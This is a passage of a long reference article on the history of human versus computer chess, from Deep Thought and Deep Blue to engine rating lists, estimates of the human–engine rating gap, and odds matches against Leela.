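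| August 2009, Buenos Aires | Field of the Copa Mercosur tournament | Pocket Fritz 4 on a mobile phone | 10 | ½–9½ |

### Deep Thought

In November 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament when it defeated Bent Larsen of Denmark, a former contender for the world title. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University had built it for about $5,000. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that the machine won five other games at the event in Long Beach, California, drew one and lost one. It tied for first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles, who took the full $10,000 first prize because machines could not win money.

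Another Carnegie Mellon machine, HiTech, had beaten a grandmaster in a match two months earlier, by 3½–½. But its opponent, the former American champion Arnold Denker, had an international rating of only 2300. Larsen's defeat made a much greater impression. The chess columnist of The Spectator (1988) admitted never having truly believed that computers would defeat grandmasters.

Deep Thought was still far from beating the world champion. In October 1989 Kasparov played two games against an experimental version with six processors, which searched more than two million positions a second, and won both easily. Four months later the former champion Anatoly Karpov beat a two-processor version in a single game, after the machine made a mistake in a drawn endgame. By the summer of 1990, according to Hsu and colleagues, Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament-speed games against grandmasters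 and 86% in 14 games against international masters. Its American rating of 2552 put it in the lower half of the grandmaster range.

### Anti-computer play

Once machines could beat grandmasters, the grandmasters began to study the machines' games for weaknesses. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists the weaknesses they found. Engines played badly in closed positions, where locked pawns leave the pieces little room, and in quiet positions with nothing to attack. They seldom gave up a pawn for a lasting advantage, and they still counted a trapped piece at full value. A player could also choose an unusual opening so that the engine could not use the opening moves its programmers had stored.

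Most of these weaknesses come from the limited depth of the search. In a closed position, the right plan may be to spend ten or fifteen moves bringing pieces to better squares before opening a line, but an engine with a depth of eight plies searches only four moves ahead. The plan's benefit appears later than that, so the engine gives a useful move and a pointless one nearly the same value.

The Australian master Darryl Johansen won a game this way against Deep Thought at an artificial intelligence conference in Sydney in 1991. Johansen blocked the centre on his seventh move by pushing a pawn to d5. Black's only active plan was to advance the f-pawn two squares and attack the white centre from the side. Deep Thought never did this and made waiting moves while Johansen advanced his pawns on the other wing and then placed a knight deep in Black's position. Deep Thought's operators resigned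 after 37 moves, when further losses were unavoidable.

David Bronstein, who had played for the world title in 1951, preferred complicated positions. He gave up a pawn or so to lure the machine into overoptimistic moves, then attacked its king. In a 1993 game that Müller and Schaeffer reproduce, Hitech's rook ended up trapped, and the program was losing even though material was level. David Levy, a Scottish international master whose advice was to "do nothing but do it very well", beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984 by waiting for it to weaken its own position.

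These methods did not always work. In 1995 Susan Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, followed the usual advice by simplifying into an endgame against the program MChess Pro, which outplayed her.

Two series of tournaments show how the balance was changing. In the Aegon tournaments in The Hague, equal numbers of people and computers played only against the other side. The computers first came out ahead in 1993, by 98½–93½, and narrowly won the last event in 1997. But Müller and Schaeffer warn that the line-ups varied too much from year to year for a fair comparison. The Harvard Cup in the United States is easier to interpret because only grandmasters could play for the human side. The grandmasters won all six events between 1989 and 1995, but the computers' share of the points rose from 16% in the first to 35% in the last. Each player had 25 minutes a game, which probably favoured the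 computers. In 1994 the program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in London, then lost to Viswanathan Anand in the next round.

### Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997

IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team in 1989 and funded its successor, Deep Blue. By 1996 Deep Blue could examine 100 million positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. It won the opening game of a six-game match against Kasparov in Philadelphia on 10 February 1996, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a classical game.

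Kasparov still won the match 4–2. The turning point was the fifth game, in which the IBM team declined his offer of a draw after 23 moves and Deep Blue lost. The sixth was a model of anti-computer play. Kasparov slowly improved his position while Deep Blue made little progress, until its pieces were crammed into a corner and only its king could move freely.

In the rematch, held in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997, Kasparov faced an upgraded Deep Blue that was about twice as fast. He won the first game and lost the second, and the next three were draws. In the sixth he chose a dubious line of the Caro–Kann Defence that allows White to sacrifice a knight. The sacrifice was well known to be strong, but Kasparov reasoned that a computer would not give up a piece unless it could calculate a concrete gain. Deep Blue played it, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½ and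 became the first machine to win a match against a world champion.

### The dispute over 1997

The second game caused most of the dispute. On moves 36 and 37 Deep Blue could have won pawns by force, but it exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved a bishop to a strong central square. Kasparov thought this too subtle for a computer and suggested that a grandmaster had intervened. IBM denied this and said that people had changed the program only between games, as the rules allowed, to correct weaknesses that the match had exposed. Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's logs. IBM refused at the time but later published the logs online.

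There is little evidence for the charge. Winning the pawns would have given Kasparov strong counterplay, so a search that went far enough past the captures could have led the machine to avoid them. Near the end of the same game, Deep Blue also moved its king to the wrong square, a serious mistake that a grandmaster secretly supervising the machine might be expected to prevent. Kasparov resigned a move later, and his friends told him the next morning that he could have forced a draw by checking the king repeatedly.

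Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, credited its win to custom chips and their use in parallel, deeper search of critical lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The database may account for some of the humanlike moves early in a game, since Deep Blue used it to choose moves after its prepared openings ended. It cannot explain the disputed moves of the second game, which came long after play had moved beyond the positions in the database.

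Kasparov also complained about the conditions. The IBM team could study hundreds of his games, but he had no access to recent games by Deep Blue. He also said that IBM had presented the match to him as a scientific project when it only wanted the publicity of beating him. He asked for another match, but IBM refused, and Deep Blue never played him again. The machine stayed in operation for several years, despite reports that IBM had dismantled it.

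Six games were too few to show who was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each would win a six-game match about 39% of the time, and the rest would be tied. A player rated 100 points lower would still win about one match in ten. Over the two matches together, Kasparov scored 6½ points to Deep Blue's 5½. The program also changed between games in 1997, so Kasparov did not face one fixed opponent in that match.

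Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, later examined the 1997 games with the commercial program Fritz on a laptop. In a foreword to the book by Müller and Schaeffer, he recalls being surprised that Fritz seemed to play better than Deep Blue. The two programs chose the same move nine times out of ten when deep calculation was needed, and Fritz's choices were usually slightly better when the move depended on judgement. Kramnik is convinced that Kasparov was much stronger than Deep Blue and lost because of nerves. This is one expert's reading of six games, and Fritz never played Deep Blue in a match. Still, because the programs so often chose the same move, it is less likely that a person chose Deep Blue's. Kasparov said in 2016 that his research for a book had raised his respect for the IBM team but lowered his opinion of both sides' play.

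### Level matches against ordinary computers

Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine, but commercial programs were catching up. In 1998 Rebel 10 beat Anand, then ranked second in the world, by 5–3. But six of the eight games were fast, and Anand won the two at classical speed 1½–½. In 2000 Deep Junior played in a strong grandmaster tournament in Dortmund, over the objections of some of the players, and scored half the points, with a loss to Kramnik.

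Kramnik's match against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002 avoided most of the problems of 1997. The programmers had to freeze the program beforehand, and Kramnik received a copy to practise against for several months. If a game lasted more than 56 moves, he could adjourn it and analyse the position overnight with Fritz. These terms arguably favoured him. He led 3–1 after four games, having won two with patient anti-computer play. In the fifth game he lost a piece to a simple oversight. In the sixth he sacrificed a piece for an attack, but Fritz defended accurately. Kramnik resigned, although later analysis suggested that the position was a draw. The match ended 4–4.

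Kasparov drew two matches the following year. In the last game of the first, against Deep Junior, he offered a draw from a decent position, later saying he feared he would blunder. In the second, against X3D Fritz, he wore 3D glasses and spoke his moves to a virtual board. He lost one game through a single mistake and won another.

Across these three matches, Kramnik and Kasparov, two of the best players in the world, scored 9 points out of 18 against programs running on computers that anyone could buy. Their losses followed a pattern in which they could outplay the machine for hours and then lose because of one mistake, since the machine almost always exploited such mistakes.

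### Bilbao and London, 2004–2005

A human team first lost clearly to computers in Bilbao, Spain, from 6 to 9 October 2004. The team was Veselin Topalov, then fifth in the world, Ruslan Ponomariov, who had held FIDE's version of the world title, and Sergey Karjakin, aged 14. They lost 8½–3½, and their only win was Karjakin's against Deep Junior.

Hydra, a special-purpose machine in Abu Dhabi, used 16 processors and scored 3½ out of 4. Fritz scored the same on an ordinary 1.7 GHz laptop in the playing hall. Custom hardware no longer seemed necessary for beating grandmasters rated around 2700.

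Levy (2004), in *Bilbao Man vs Machine*, thought the score exaggerated the difference in strength, because the grandmasters had prepared badly. But his account of how they lost suggests that better preparation would not have been enough. On the last day all three grandmasters reached promising positions but scored only half a point between them. According to Levy, a grandmaster may play at a 2750 level for 95% of a game and choose the second- or third-best move in the rest. A human opponent will usually make mistakes too, but the engines seldom did.

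In June 2005 Hydra, now with 64 processors, played Michael Adams of England, who was ranked seventh in the world. Adams drew one of the six games and lost the other five. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) quotes him as saying that Hydra often played "human-style chess, which is strange".

Three former FIDE champions, Ponomariov, Rustam Kasimdzhanov and Alexander Khalifman, tried again in Bilbao from 20 to 23 November 2005. The games were at classical speed, with two hours for the first 40 moves and one more hour for the rest. Fritz again ran on a laptop. The machines won 8–4, with five wins, one loss and six draws.

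### Why closed positions stopped working

By 2005 people could still get the closed positions they would have welcomed ten years earlier, but they could no longer do much with them. Pawns blocked the centre in four of that year's Bilbao games, as ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) describes, and the grandmasters lost two of these and drew two. They had the handicap of playing Black in all four, and four games are too few to prove much.

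In the first of these games, Kasimdzhanov aimed six pieces at Hydra's king, but he had to leave a pawn undefended on the other side of the board to bring up the sixth. Hydra took the pawn, stopped the attack and won. In the last game, Ponomariov and Deep Junior moved their pieces back and forth for almost 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and eventually drew.

A closed position keeps the engine from using its strengths, but to win, the person has to open it at some point, and then calculation matters again. Kasimdzhanov ran into this problem in an exhibition game against a free version of Fritz in June 2005. According to IEEE Spectrum, the grandmaster Lev Alburt estimated that after 21 moves Kasimdzhanov would have had about an 80% chance of winning against another top grandmaster. Two moves later Kasimdzhanov had opened the position too early, and the win, if there still was one,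 had become very hard to find. The game ended in a draw with less than three minutes left on his clock.

The engines had also improved in quiet positions. About 18 months earlier, Fritz's publisher, ChessBase, had started adding more chess knowledge to the program so that it would favour lines in which its pieces reached better squares. Fritz now searched about 16 plies, twice as deep as the eight-ply engine in the earlier example. A plan had to be much longer to extend beyond its search depth, which gave a person more chances to make a mistake while carrying it out.

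### Kramnik's defeat, and a phone

Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, played Deep Fritz again in Bonn from 25 November to 5 December 2006. As before, he received a copy of the program in advance, though the final version had updated openings. The rules also let him see the program's opening information on its screen while it was playing stored moves. The organisers paid him €500,000 to play and would have doubled it if he had won.

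He drew the first game, in which several commentators thought he had missed a win. In the second, he overlooked a threat of checkmate in one move in a level position and lost. Three more draws left him a point behind, so he needed to win the last game to tie the match. He chose a sharp opening, the Sicilian Defence, but Deep Fritz beat him decisively, winning the match 4–2.

Less than three years later, a program running on a phone won a tournament that included strong masters. Pocket Fritz 4, on an HTC Touch HD with a 528 MHz processor, won nine games and drew one at the Copa Mercosur in Buenos Aires in August 2009. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. The field was well below world championship level, so the result is weaker evidence than Kramnik's defeat of how engines compared with the best players.

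### The last human win

Ponomariov's win over Fritz in Bilbao on 21 November 2005 is often called the last by a person against a top engine under tournament conditions, though it was not a model of anti-computer play. Fritz mistakenly gave up a pawn in the opening for faster development, and Ponomariov slowly took control. On move 31 he pushed a pawn two squares to attack Fritz's queen. With his hand still on the pawn, he remembered that a black pawn could capture it *en passant*, as if it had moved only one square. He had touched the pawn, so he had to move it. Levy, the arbiter, reports in *Bilbao* (2005) that Ponomariov wanted to resign.

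Eight moves later Fritz had a winning position against Ponomariov. Exchanging queens would have kept the advantage, but Fritz moved a bishop to attack another piece. The move looked good within its search depth of about 16 plies. Its operator resigned 17 plies later, and even then the material on the board did not show that Fritz was lost. Fritz still had a bishop and a knight for a rook, but was about to lose more material because of a white pawn. A 16-ply search could hardly have detected this when Fritz chose the bishop move.

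The recorded events on even terms support the claim that nobody has won since. Machines won two games and drew four in the remaining two rounds in Bilbao, and the machine had the same result in Kramnik's match. An earlier version of Pocket Fritz won six games and drew four at the 2008 Copa Mercosur, and its successor won nine and drew one a year later. Also in 2008, the engine Rybka won one and drew one of two even games against Vadim Milov, who was rated 2705. People drew 14 of these 34 games and won none.

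The claim covers only serious games at normal speed against one of the strongest engines of the day. It excludes casual and blitz games, games against weaker programs, and games in which the engine gave a handicap, such as those Milov won against Rybka. There could also be an unpublished exception. Ponomariov's win has remained the last partly because top players soon stopped playing serious games against the strongest engines.

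### Why even matches ended

After Bilbao, Levy (2005) wrote in *8:4 final score for the machines* that he saw little point in anyone outside the world's top ten playing a leading program, and he wondered whether even ten was too many. Kramnik was the obvious remaining candidate, and he lost a year later. The computer scientist Monty Newborn, who had followed these contests for decades, said "The science is done" and saw nothing to gain from another match.

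The earlier matches were attractive because nobody knew who would win. IBM backed its team partly for the recognition that a victory would bring, as Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, explains in an interview quoted by Müller and Schaeffer. Once beating the champion was no longer news, a company could not win that recognition. The champions also had less reason to play, because a win had become very unlikely and a loss would only confirm what everyone expected. Kramnik says that beating a top program was still possible in 2006, though difficult, and that by about 2010 people had no chance.

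Later matches therefore tested different things, usually by giving the person a head start or some help. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the grandmaster Naroditsky describes one such experiment, to find out whether a grandmaster helped by a weaker engine could hold off a stronger one.

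## How large the rating gap is, and how well it is known

The gap is usually estimated by subtracting Carlsen's record rating of 2882 from the best engines' ratings of about 3650, which gives about 770 points. By the Elo formula, the engine's expected score is then 0.988, so the person would score a little over one point in 100 games, equal to two or three draws.

The size of the gap is uncertain partly because it depends on which ratings are compared, since Carlsen's current rating of 2804 would make it nearly 850 points. A bigger problem is that people and engines are rated in separate pools and almost never play each other. Only a few old games connect the two scales. Regan estimates that the number of notable games between people and computers at tournament speed is in the low hundreds over 40 years, with at most a dozen for any one version of a machine.

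### The engine lists

Volunteers compile the main engine rating lists by having programs play each other on home computers. The best known come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT).

| List | Time for each engine | Hardware | A leading engine and its rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF, May 2023 | 40 moves in 2 hours, then 20 moves an hour | Eight-core Ryzen 7 | Leela, 3610 |
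| CEGT 40/20, February 2026 | 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move | One processor | Stockfish 18, 3612 |
| CCRL 40/15, January 2026 | 40 moves in 15 minutes, repeating | Time adjusted to an Intel i7-4770K | Stockfish 17.1, about 3600 |
| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | 2 minutes plus 1 second a move | Time adjusted to an Intel i7-4770K | Stockfish 17.1 on eight processors, 3792 |

Only SSDF tried to anchor its ratings to human ratings. It used several hundred serious tournament games between computers and people, and repeatedly found that its ratings were too high. In the forum thread *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), John Kominek, who measures engines as a hobby, quotes the Chessprogramming wiki's record of the corrections. SSDF lowered the whole list every year from 1985 to 1989, then by another 100 points in 2000 because the top ratings looked too high compared with those of people. The corrections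 add up to about 280 points. When SSDF bought faster computers, it played the old machines against the new ones to keep the scale continuous, so its later ratings depend on old human games and a long chain of engine games.

An engine's rating also depends on the computer it runs on. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) lists the engine Arasan 23.4 at 3524 on the eight-core machine and 3439 on an older four-core one. Both figures come from only a few hundred games, but a difference of about 85 points is plausible. The SSDF time limit, given in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020), is the only one of the four that matches classical chess.

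To correct for differences in hardware, each CCRL tester runs a standard speed test and adjusts the thinking time to match the reference processor. In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* (nimh), Graham Banks, one of the testers, explains that a fast four-core machine gets 15 minutes for 40 moves, while an old one gets 32.

The CCRL and CEGT lists contain no games against people. Their software calculates all the ratings at once from the full set of results. The results determine the rating differences between engines, but the testers choose the overall level. Pohl (2026), who runs a smaller list, is open about this choice. He sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because, he says, engine chess has had no realistic Elo numbers since engines became superhuman.

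Two lists can also agree on the top engines and disagree on weaker ones. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped to develop the engines Rybka and Komodo, notes in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that CCRL's 40/15 list and CEGT's 40/20 list give similar ratings around 3500. For engines about as strong as good amateurs, CCRL's ratings are perhaps 200 to 250 points higher. Kaufman attributes this to the different programs that calculate the ratings. The gap between a good amateur and a top engine is therefore wider by about that much on CEGT's list, even though both lists draw on millions of games or close to it.

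### Why the blitz rating is higher

De Billoëz noticed that Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3800 points on CCRL's blitz list and 3600 on the slower one, and concluded that at least one figure must be wrong. Kominek replied that both can be right, because the lists are separate pools and each describes only its own results. According to *The latest CCRL update (1st August 2025)* (2025), the blitz list began in 2020, while the slower one is almost 20 years old.

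Rating differences should also be wider in faster games, because engines gain points by exploiting mistakes and make fewer mistakes when they have more time to search. In Kominek's tests, recent versions of Stockfish differed most when they searched between about 16,000 and 260,000 nodes a move. Top hardware searches roughly 2 billion nodes a move in blitz and more than 100 billion in classical chess, so every normal time control is well past that range. With more time, more games end in draws and the ratings move closer together. CEGT's figures show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The engine Obsidian 16 is rated about 3650 on a faster CEGT list and, according to Schüle, 3595 on the 40/20 list.

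The gap between people and engines probably depends on the time control too. In the thread *REAL ENGINES ELO COMPARED TO HUMANS?* (Morales, 2021), Kaufman discussed Stockfish 13 restricted to a nominal strength of 2850. From its results in 500 blitz games against Leela, he estimated that it would rate above 3200 on CCRL's blitz scale. He was convinced that Carlsen or Nakamura would get no more than a couple of draws in ten games against it with two minutes each plus a second a move. He thought 2850 might be about right at classical speed, though he had no data for that. If so, the same program could be equal to the world's best players in a long game and about 400 points stronger in a very short one.

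### A chain through Pocket Fritz

Another way to estimate the gap is to start with the rating of an engine that played people and add the rating difference between that engine and a modern one. A contributor to Morales's thread did this with Pocket Fritz 4, the phone program that scored 9½ out of 10 in Buenos Aires in 2009. Its performance rating, the rating at which a player would be expected to get that score, was 2938. Pocket Fritz 4 used the engine Hiarcs 13.1, and Stockfish 13 was 828 points above Hiarcs 13.1 on CEGT's 40/20 list. Adding the two gives 3766, which is 884 points above Carlsen's record.

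The starting value is very uncertain. Kaufman pointed out that half a point less would have lowered the performance rating by about 125 points. Luck could account for much more than that. A program that on average won 58% of its games against this field, drew 28% and lost 14% would be rated around 2590, about 350 points below the performance rating, but would still score 9½ or better out of 10 in about one tournament in 40. There is no useful upper limit, because a far stronger program could also have given up one draw in ten games.

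Regan provides a second measure by rating players on how closely their moves agree with those of a strong engine, regardless of the game's result. On 290 moves from the tournament, this method gives Pocket Fritz a rating of 2905, plus or minus 165, and its opponents 2250. That supports the performance rating and narrows the range, though Regan cautions that the method in effect measures similarity to the engine Rybka 3 and that its ratings above 2900 need some defence.

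Correcting for hardware raises the estimate. The contributor found that a single core of a notebook computer ran the same engine 20 times faster than the phone. That speedup adds about 190 points at Carlini's 70 points per tripling of time, or 260 at the Deep Blue team's 200 points per tenfold increase. CEGT rated Hiarcs on ordinary computers, so its Hiarcs was stronger than the one that played in Buenos Aires, and Stockfish would be further ahead of people than the sum implies. However, CEGT's games are faster than classical ones, which offsets part of this difference.

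The 828 points are also uncertain, because Kaufman's comparison found larger rating differences on CEGT than on CCRL. If they are about a fifth larger across the whole range, the 828 points would be about 690 on CCRL, and the sum would fall to around 3630. Depending on these choices, the chain gives anything from about 3400 to just over 4000.

Kaufman has a better starting point in Rybka 2.3.2a, a 2007 engine that played several matches against grandmasters. Rybka gave up a pawn in some matches, and in others kept all its pieces but had less time, a restricted opening book and Black in every game. Kaufman, who worked on the engine, estimated from these results that it performed somewhat above 2900 on the human scale at classical speed. CCRL's slower list rated it 2961 on one processor and 3017 on four, so he judged that the list was perhaps 50 points too high at that level. Taking 50 points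 off Stockfish 17.1's rating of about 3600 leaves 3550, about 670 above Carlsen's record. This assumes that a rating point between 3000 and 3600 is worth the same on CCRL's scale as on the human one.

An experiment by Kominek shows how misleading ratings from such a chain can be. He played several versions of Stockfish against each other with up to 262,144 nodes a move. Beyond that limit, he played each version only against copies of itself with more or fewer nodes, and added up the rating differences. Stockfish 10's rating rose above 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. But Kominek has no doubt that version 15.1 would beat version 10 easily at equal nodes. Version 10 had a higher rating because it was better at beating weaker copies of itself. It also reached a higher rating than Stockfish 11, but Stockfish 11 scored 55.6% against it in a 648-game match at equal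 nodes. Errors of this kind can be far larger than the margins printed beside the ratings, which account only for chance.

### Draws and unbalanced openings

Two strong engines usually draw from a level position, even if one is clearly better. In the CCRL (2026) blitz list, the engine Reckless drew 89.9% of its 1,590 games. An engine that draws nine games in ten and wins the rest scores 55%, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of only 35 points. Its measured lead can grow only if it wins some of the games it now draws.

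The measured rating gap between engines depends on the starting position. Kominek compared 324 starting positions that keep the kings and rooks on their usual squares and rearrange the other pieces. For each position, he calculated the gap between the ten highest-rated engines and a group of 12 rated about 160 points lower. The gap was smallest, at 84 points, in a position where 81% of the games were draws, and largest, at 245 points, in one where 52% were draws. The normal starting position of chess had the third-smallest gap.

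Testers therefore often start games from openings that already favour White, and play each opening twice so that both engines get the better side. Pohl's 27,000 games from such positions produced 9,835 wins for White, 40 for Black and 17,125 draws. The stronger engine gains most of its points by winning with White and drawing with Black. Some developers count each pair of games as a single contest. The Stockfish project reported that version 15 was 36 Elo points ahead of version 14 and, in the same test, won nine times as many pairs as it lost. If the drawn pairs are left out, that ratio corresponds to 382 points.

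These methods rank engines well, but they make the distance to people harder to judge, because people play from the normal position. Peter Berger, another contributor to De Billoëz's thread, sometimes plays the latest engines against the much older Crafty from that position at classical speed. He reports that Crafty always gets at least one draw in about ten games. On CCRL's blitz list, Crafty 25.3 is 819 points below Stockfish 17.1, which implies one draw in 56 games. One draw in ten would correspond to a gap of about 510 points. Berger's games are informal and their results are unpublished, but they suggest that a careful player far below the top can draw more often than the lists imply.

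The Computer Chess Index (2026), a project that rates engines through controlled matches, also ran some of its engines as bots on the website Lichess. It found that a difference of 100 points in its own matches corresponded to about 55 on Lichess. At that rate, a 770-point gap between engines would be about 420 points on Lichess. But the project does not consider the two scales directly comparable, and a straight line fitted to a set of bots may not hold for the strongest engines or for grandmasters.

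### Is there a highest possible rating?

If chess is a draw with best play, no opponent can do better than draw against a player who never makes a losing mistake. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Frederic Friedel (2026), a co-founder of ChessBase, concludes that ratings must therefore have a ceiling, which he puts at about 4000. He argues that an engine at this level sees far enough ahead to get at least a draw in any game. The article doesn't calculate the figure. Friedel asked ChatGPT to draw a curve that levels off at 4000 and called the result approximately the answer he was seeking. A reader recalled estimating a ceiling of about 3800 around 2010, by projecting how the share of draws between computers rose with their ratings and thinking time. The reader now thought 3700 might be closer.

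Regan gives the argument a more exact form. Suppose that today's best engine has rating R and could draw a share d of its games against any opponent at all, even a perfect one. At worst it loses the others, so its score is d/2. The opponent's lead over it can then be no larger than

x = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

and no player can earn a rating above R + x by playing this engine.

| Share of games the engine can always draw | Largest possible lead over it |
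|---|---|
| 90% | 35 |
| 75% | 89 |
| 50% | 191 |
| 25% | 338 |
| 10% | 512 |

The formula converts a proposed ceiling into a win rate for a perfect player. If the best engine is rated 3650, a ceiling of 4000 implies that a perfect player would beat it in about three games out of four, and a ceiling of 3800 implies about four in ten. The best engines now draw most of their games with each other from level positions, which makes the lower ceiling look more likely. But a perfect player might find weaknesses that no existing engine can exploit, and nobody can measure d without a perfect player to test against.

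A ceiling of 4000 is meaningful only for a specified list. Pohl has Stockfish 19 at 3905, and on his scale a perfect player rated 4000 would beat it in only about a quarter of their games. On CCRL's list for Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, Banks already shows 16 engines above 4000, led by Reckless at 4101, though none of them plays perfectly. That list has its own rating level and starting positions, so it does not refute Friedel's claim about ordinary chess. Ratings on a single list also shift over time. Stockfish 18 had 4103 points on the Chess960 list in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) and 4093 six months later, although the program was the same.

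A perfect player may not have the highest rating. Many moves in a level position keep the draw, and a perfect player has no reason to prefer the one that is hardest to answer. An engine that accepts slightly worse positions to set its opponents difficult problems could score better against fallible players and be rated higher.

### Rybka and Komodo give odds

Odds games avoid the problem of separate rating pools because a person and an engine play each other, with the engine handicapped enough to leave the result in doubt. Masters used to give odds to amateurs, and Rybka's developers revived the practice after games on equal terms had become too one-sided.

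In handicap games, Rybka's advantage over a strong grandmaster was worth roughly a pawn. In 2007 it gave Jaan Ehlvest a pawn in each of eight games and won 5½–2½. The next year it drew an eight-game match 4–4 with Roman Dzindzichashvili at "pawn and move", meaning that the engine played Black and started without its f-pawn. Vadim Milov, who had not beaten Rybka on even terms, came out ahead in the games with a handicap.

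Komodo later took over this role. In January 2016 it beat Nakamura 2½–1½ in four games, giving him a different small advantage in each, such as a pawn or a few extra moves at the start. A knight was still too large a handicap in 2020, when Komodo played the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon at knight odds and lost a six-game rapid match 5–1.

### An engine that expects mistakes

Komodo lost partly because of how ordinary engines choose moves. They use minimax, which assumes the opponent will always make the best reply. That assumption is sensible in a level game against another engine, but an engine that starts a knight down is losing against best replies whatever it plays.

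Suppose an engine playing a grandmaster without one of its knights can choose between two moves. After the first, several good replies keep the grandmaster's extra knight safe, and a grandmaster goes wrong in 5% of games. After the second, one reply wins even more quickly, but it is hard to find, and a grandmaster misses it in 40% of games. Minimax selects the first move because its worst case is better for the engine. An engine that accounts for the likely replies picks the second. It will also avoid exchanging pieces, since each exchange makes the extra knight count for more and gives the grandmaster fewer chances to make a mistake.

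Leela is well suited to odds games because its search relies on a neural network's forecast of the result, and training the network differently changes its forecasts. The volunteers who develop Leela built special networks for odds games and put them on Lichess as bots. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) credits the switch to a specialised network with a tremendous improvement at knight odds. Even amateurs can notice a striking difference from an ordinary engine. One player rated around 2100 on Lichess reported beating Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt, but being crushed by a Leela bot from a position that should have been an easy win.

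### Leela's results against grandmasters

Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster rated 2687, played the knight-odds bot in 2024. *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* gives the terms as first to six wins and describes him as the highest-rated player on record to take knight odds from an engine. He lost the match, with one win, seven draws and six defeats. In the ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, he lost six and drew four. In the four slower games, he won one and drew three.

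The developers concluded that strong players needed more time, and arranged an eight-game match at classical speed with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin from 25 to 27 January 2025. Benjamin, rated about 2470, lost at least one game but won the match. Kaufman wrote in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that Leela had come close enough that beating grandmasters under these conditions was a realistic goal.

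Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, tried the bot in May 2025 at three minutes plus two seconds. According to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*, he planned to play three games but played 16. He won the first, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. He scored 12.5%, while other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

| Player | Handicap | Time for each side | Games | Human score |
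|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, 2024 | Knight | Slower than 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | 4 | 2½–1½ |
| Liang, 2024 | Knight | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | 10 | 2–8 |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | Classical | 8 | Won |
| Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | 16 | 2–14 |
| Nakamura, later | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | 14 | 4½–9½ |

Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the rook match was the last of three Nakamura played against Leela bots. The other two were at knight odds and queen odds. He drew the queen-odds match, which was bullet chess, with only a minute or so per player. Nakamura expected the rook to help him more than it did, and he had White in eight of the 14 games. He went from 338 rating points behind at knight odds to 130 behind at rook odds, a gain of about 210. But the developers had upgraded the bot's hardware between those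 two matches, so the extra material was probably worth more than that.

Games in which the engine starts without a rook are now becoming competitive at classical speed too. After an event in Jerusalem, the Leela Chess Zero project wrote that rook odds no longer guarantee that a master will win a long game, although everyone had assumed for decades that they did.

### From material to rating points

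To convert an odds result into a rating gap, we need to know how many rating points the missing piece is worth. Kaufman has estimated that a knight is worth around 1,000 points to a player of about international master strength. It is worth less at lower levels. When Kaufman was rated about 2400, he reckoned that he broke even giving knight odds to students rated about 1800, which implies a value of about 600 points. Among beginners a knight is worth very little, because they so often lose pieces by accident.

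If a knight is worth 1,000 rating points to a grandmaster, each result above implies that the engine's rating in even games is the person's rating plus 1,000, corrected for the score.

| Match at knight odds | Person's rating | Person's score | Implied engine rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smerdon against Komodo, rapid | About 2500 | 83% | 3220 |
| Liang against Leela, slower games | 2687 | 62.5% | 3600 |
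| Liang against Leela, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | 2687 | 20% | 3930 |
| Nakamura against Leela, 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | About 2800 | 12.5% | 4140 |

Liang's results are broadly consistent with the engine lists. They imply an engine rating of about 3600 in slower games and several hundred points more in blitz. The agreement on 3600 is partly luck, since the figure comes from four games, and a loss for Liang instead of a draw would have raised it by nearly 90 points. The value of the knight is even less certain. Kaufman's reasoning suggests it should be worth more than 1,000 points to someone of Liang's strength in a slow game, and less in blitz, where even grandmasters lose pieces. Correcting for this would bring the slow and fast estimates closer together. The table also counts the engine's skill at setting problems for its opponent as general strength, which probably explains part of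 the difference between Komodo and Leela.

Without any conversion, the match results indicate that an extra knight roughly makes up the difference between Leela and an ordinary grandmaster at classical speed. But it is not nearly enough for the second-best player in the world when each side has three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move.

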